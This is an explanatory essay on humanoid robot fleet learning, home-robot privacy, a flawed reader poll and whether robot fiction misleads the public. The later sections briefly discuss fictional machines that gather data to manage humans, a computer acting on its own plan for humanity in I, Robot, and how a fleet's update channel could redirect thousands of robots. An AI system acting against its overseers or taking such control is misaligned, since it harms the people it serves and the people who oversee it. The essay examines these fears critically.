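Robot makers present shared learning as a reason to buy, as SoftBank did with Pepper in 2014. In June 2025 Brett Adcock, the head of the American humanoid maker Figure, said in an interview that its robots would get better every day and "share that with the collective fleet". He contrasted them with his children, who each had to learn to walk, whereas a new robot can start with the same neural network as the others.

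In *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids* (2026), written with the help of the AI model Claude, Shimabukuro identifies this interview as the source of the popular claim that a humanoid will soon pass a new skill to millions of others within seconds, with no human oversight. People often credit the claim to Elon Musk. In its headline on the interview, OfficeChai described every robot's lessons as "instantly transmitted to the whole fleet", but the passage that Shimabukuro quotes doesn't contain the word "instantly".

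Adcock is right that a new robot doesn't have to start from nothing. The comparison with children fails when one robot learns something new, because in AgiBot's experiments what a single robot learned didn't always work on others of the same model. The network also works only for one maker's robots. Shimabukuro notes that there is currently no way to transfer a Tesla robot's policy to a Figure robot.

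He estimates that a full learning cycle takes "hours or days, not seconds". At least one part of the cycle can be faster, since *SOP* could deliver a new policy within seconds, though only in a supervised experiment. A company with robots in people's homes should test each new version before releasing it, and a careful staged release could take weeks.

Shimabukuro also repeats an industry estimate that 20 robots learn about 20 times as fast as one, though the gains in *SOP* were smaller. He is more careful about oversight. The robots may need less watching while they work, but somebody still sets their goals and approves each update, so a few people make decisions that affect the whole fleet.

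Musk described a different plan in a podcast in February 2026. He said that Tesla was preparing an "Optimus Academy", where at least 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids would practise tasks. That would be about 100 times as many robots as in AgiBot's largest experiment. He said Tesla can collect data from cars because people drive them anyway, but nobody wants a robot that doesn't work yet. A month earlier, he had acknowledged that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

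If the Academy works, Tesla could train its robots with fewer recordings from people's homes. That would ease the privacy problem, though the robots would still have learned little about how families live. 1X instead trains its robots with customers' data, and its chief executive has spoken of a "social contract" with those who share it.

Adcock has also suggested that humanoids could become a "winner-take-all" market. That prospect may attract investors, but it worries people who don't want one company to run most of the world's robots.

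### Warrants, diaries and 870 votes

Critics of home robots worry more about who might look through the cameras than about a robot uprising. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagined police with a warrant ordering a 1X employee to steer the NEO robot through an empty house and look in the owner's wallet and diary. The user conceded that this would be illegal.

Lance Ulanoff, TechRadar's editor at large, thought it very unlikely that anyone would use a NEO to search a home. He had once driven a remote-controlled robot around his own house, which unsettled his family even though he was controlling it. The following February, Sammy Azdoufal gained access to thousands of strangers' DJI vacuums. The incident showed that remote access to homes was easier than owners might have expected, though it didn't prove Ulanoff wrong, because a vacuum can't search a home as a NEO could.

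Some engineers consider the larger fears premature. Rodney Brooks's doubts about humanoids' dexterity support that view, but they aren't a reason to worry less about the robots' cameras.

TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about "an AI robot learning skills based on your in-home data". There were 870 answers:

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure about that, but a housekeeping robot would be awesome | 409 | 47% |
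| Awful and a total breach of privacy | 340 | 39% |
| What they have always dreamed of | 73 | 8% |
| Happy to let the robot train in their home | 48 | 6% |

The 409 were just under half of the 870 respondents, though Ulanoff calls them a majority. The channel had nearly half a million followers, so fewer than one in 500 answered, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. Because respondents chose to take part, the 39% doesn't carry the margin of error of about 3 percentage points that it would have in a random sample of the same size.

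The poll also combined two questions, so people who wanted a housekeeping robot but objected to the use of their data had to choose between the two. The question was about training, but it mentioned that a person could control the robot remotely, which may have made some people think of a stranger watching them. Several hundred people objected to the idea on privacy grounds, but the poll can't show how common that view is.

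Representative surveys have covered broader attitudes to AI and robots. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Eurobarometer survey published by the European Commission in February 2025, more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 84% thought workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

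People can evidently like robots and still want limits on them. But a worker's opinion of a warehouse robot is weak evidence of whether they would let a robot film their children at home. A better survey would describe a specific robot and include separate questions about a live operator, stored recordings and training. It would also include people who might visit a home with such a robot, since they would be recorded too.

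### Does fiction mislead people?

One complaint is that such stories direct attention to the wrong danger. Someone who expects a rebellion may watch for a robot that disobeys and ignore the contractor who labels its pictures. Stories can also affect how people see an ordinary fault. Deseret News (2026) discusses Asimov's stories alongside a viral video from May 2025 in which a Unitree H1 humanoid appeared to attack its handlers. The article treats this as the kind of malfunction to expect from new technology, but a viewer who knows only the films might see it as the start of an uprising.

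The opposing argument is that fiction lets people think about a problem before it becomes urgent. Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him wonder what else people might build with good intentions and come to regret. According to his friend Frederik Pohl, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Williamson that *The Humanoids* was the best non-technical description of how real AI was likely to operate. That shows at least one leading researcher took the story seriously, but it doesn't show that the story led anyone to build safer machines.

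*"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal, describes a survey of a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about the eight hopes and fears. A quarter of them thought AI meant robots, perhaps partly because of films. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. People also felt they had no control over how AI developed, and many said this was because of the power of companies and governments. These people were worried about who owns the technology as well as what it might do by itself.

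A fleet's update channel can redirect thousands of robots, so the complaint is too broad if it covers every fear of central control. *I, Robot* portrays that weakness reasonably well, except that in real cases the danger has come from intruders and careless companies, not from a computer acting on its own plan for humanity.

The complaint is much stronger on learning and data. Switching off the centre wouldn't remove a bad lesson from the robots' policies or retrieve a recording that somebody had already copied, but viewers of the film could easily conclude that it makes the robots safe. "The Evitable Conflict" and "With Folded Hands" are better guides here, because their machines collect information about people and use it to manage them. The humanoids' free trial is also closer to how a household might acquire such a robot than anything in *Terminator 2*.

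Researchers could test the effect by showing *I, Robot* to one group, an account of the leaked Roomba pictures to a second and neither to a third, then asking everyone what they would want to know before buying a household robot. If the film's viewers asked about recordings less often than the third group did, that would be good evidence that the film had drawn their attention away from the problem.
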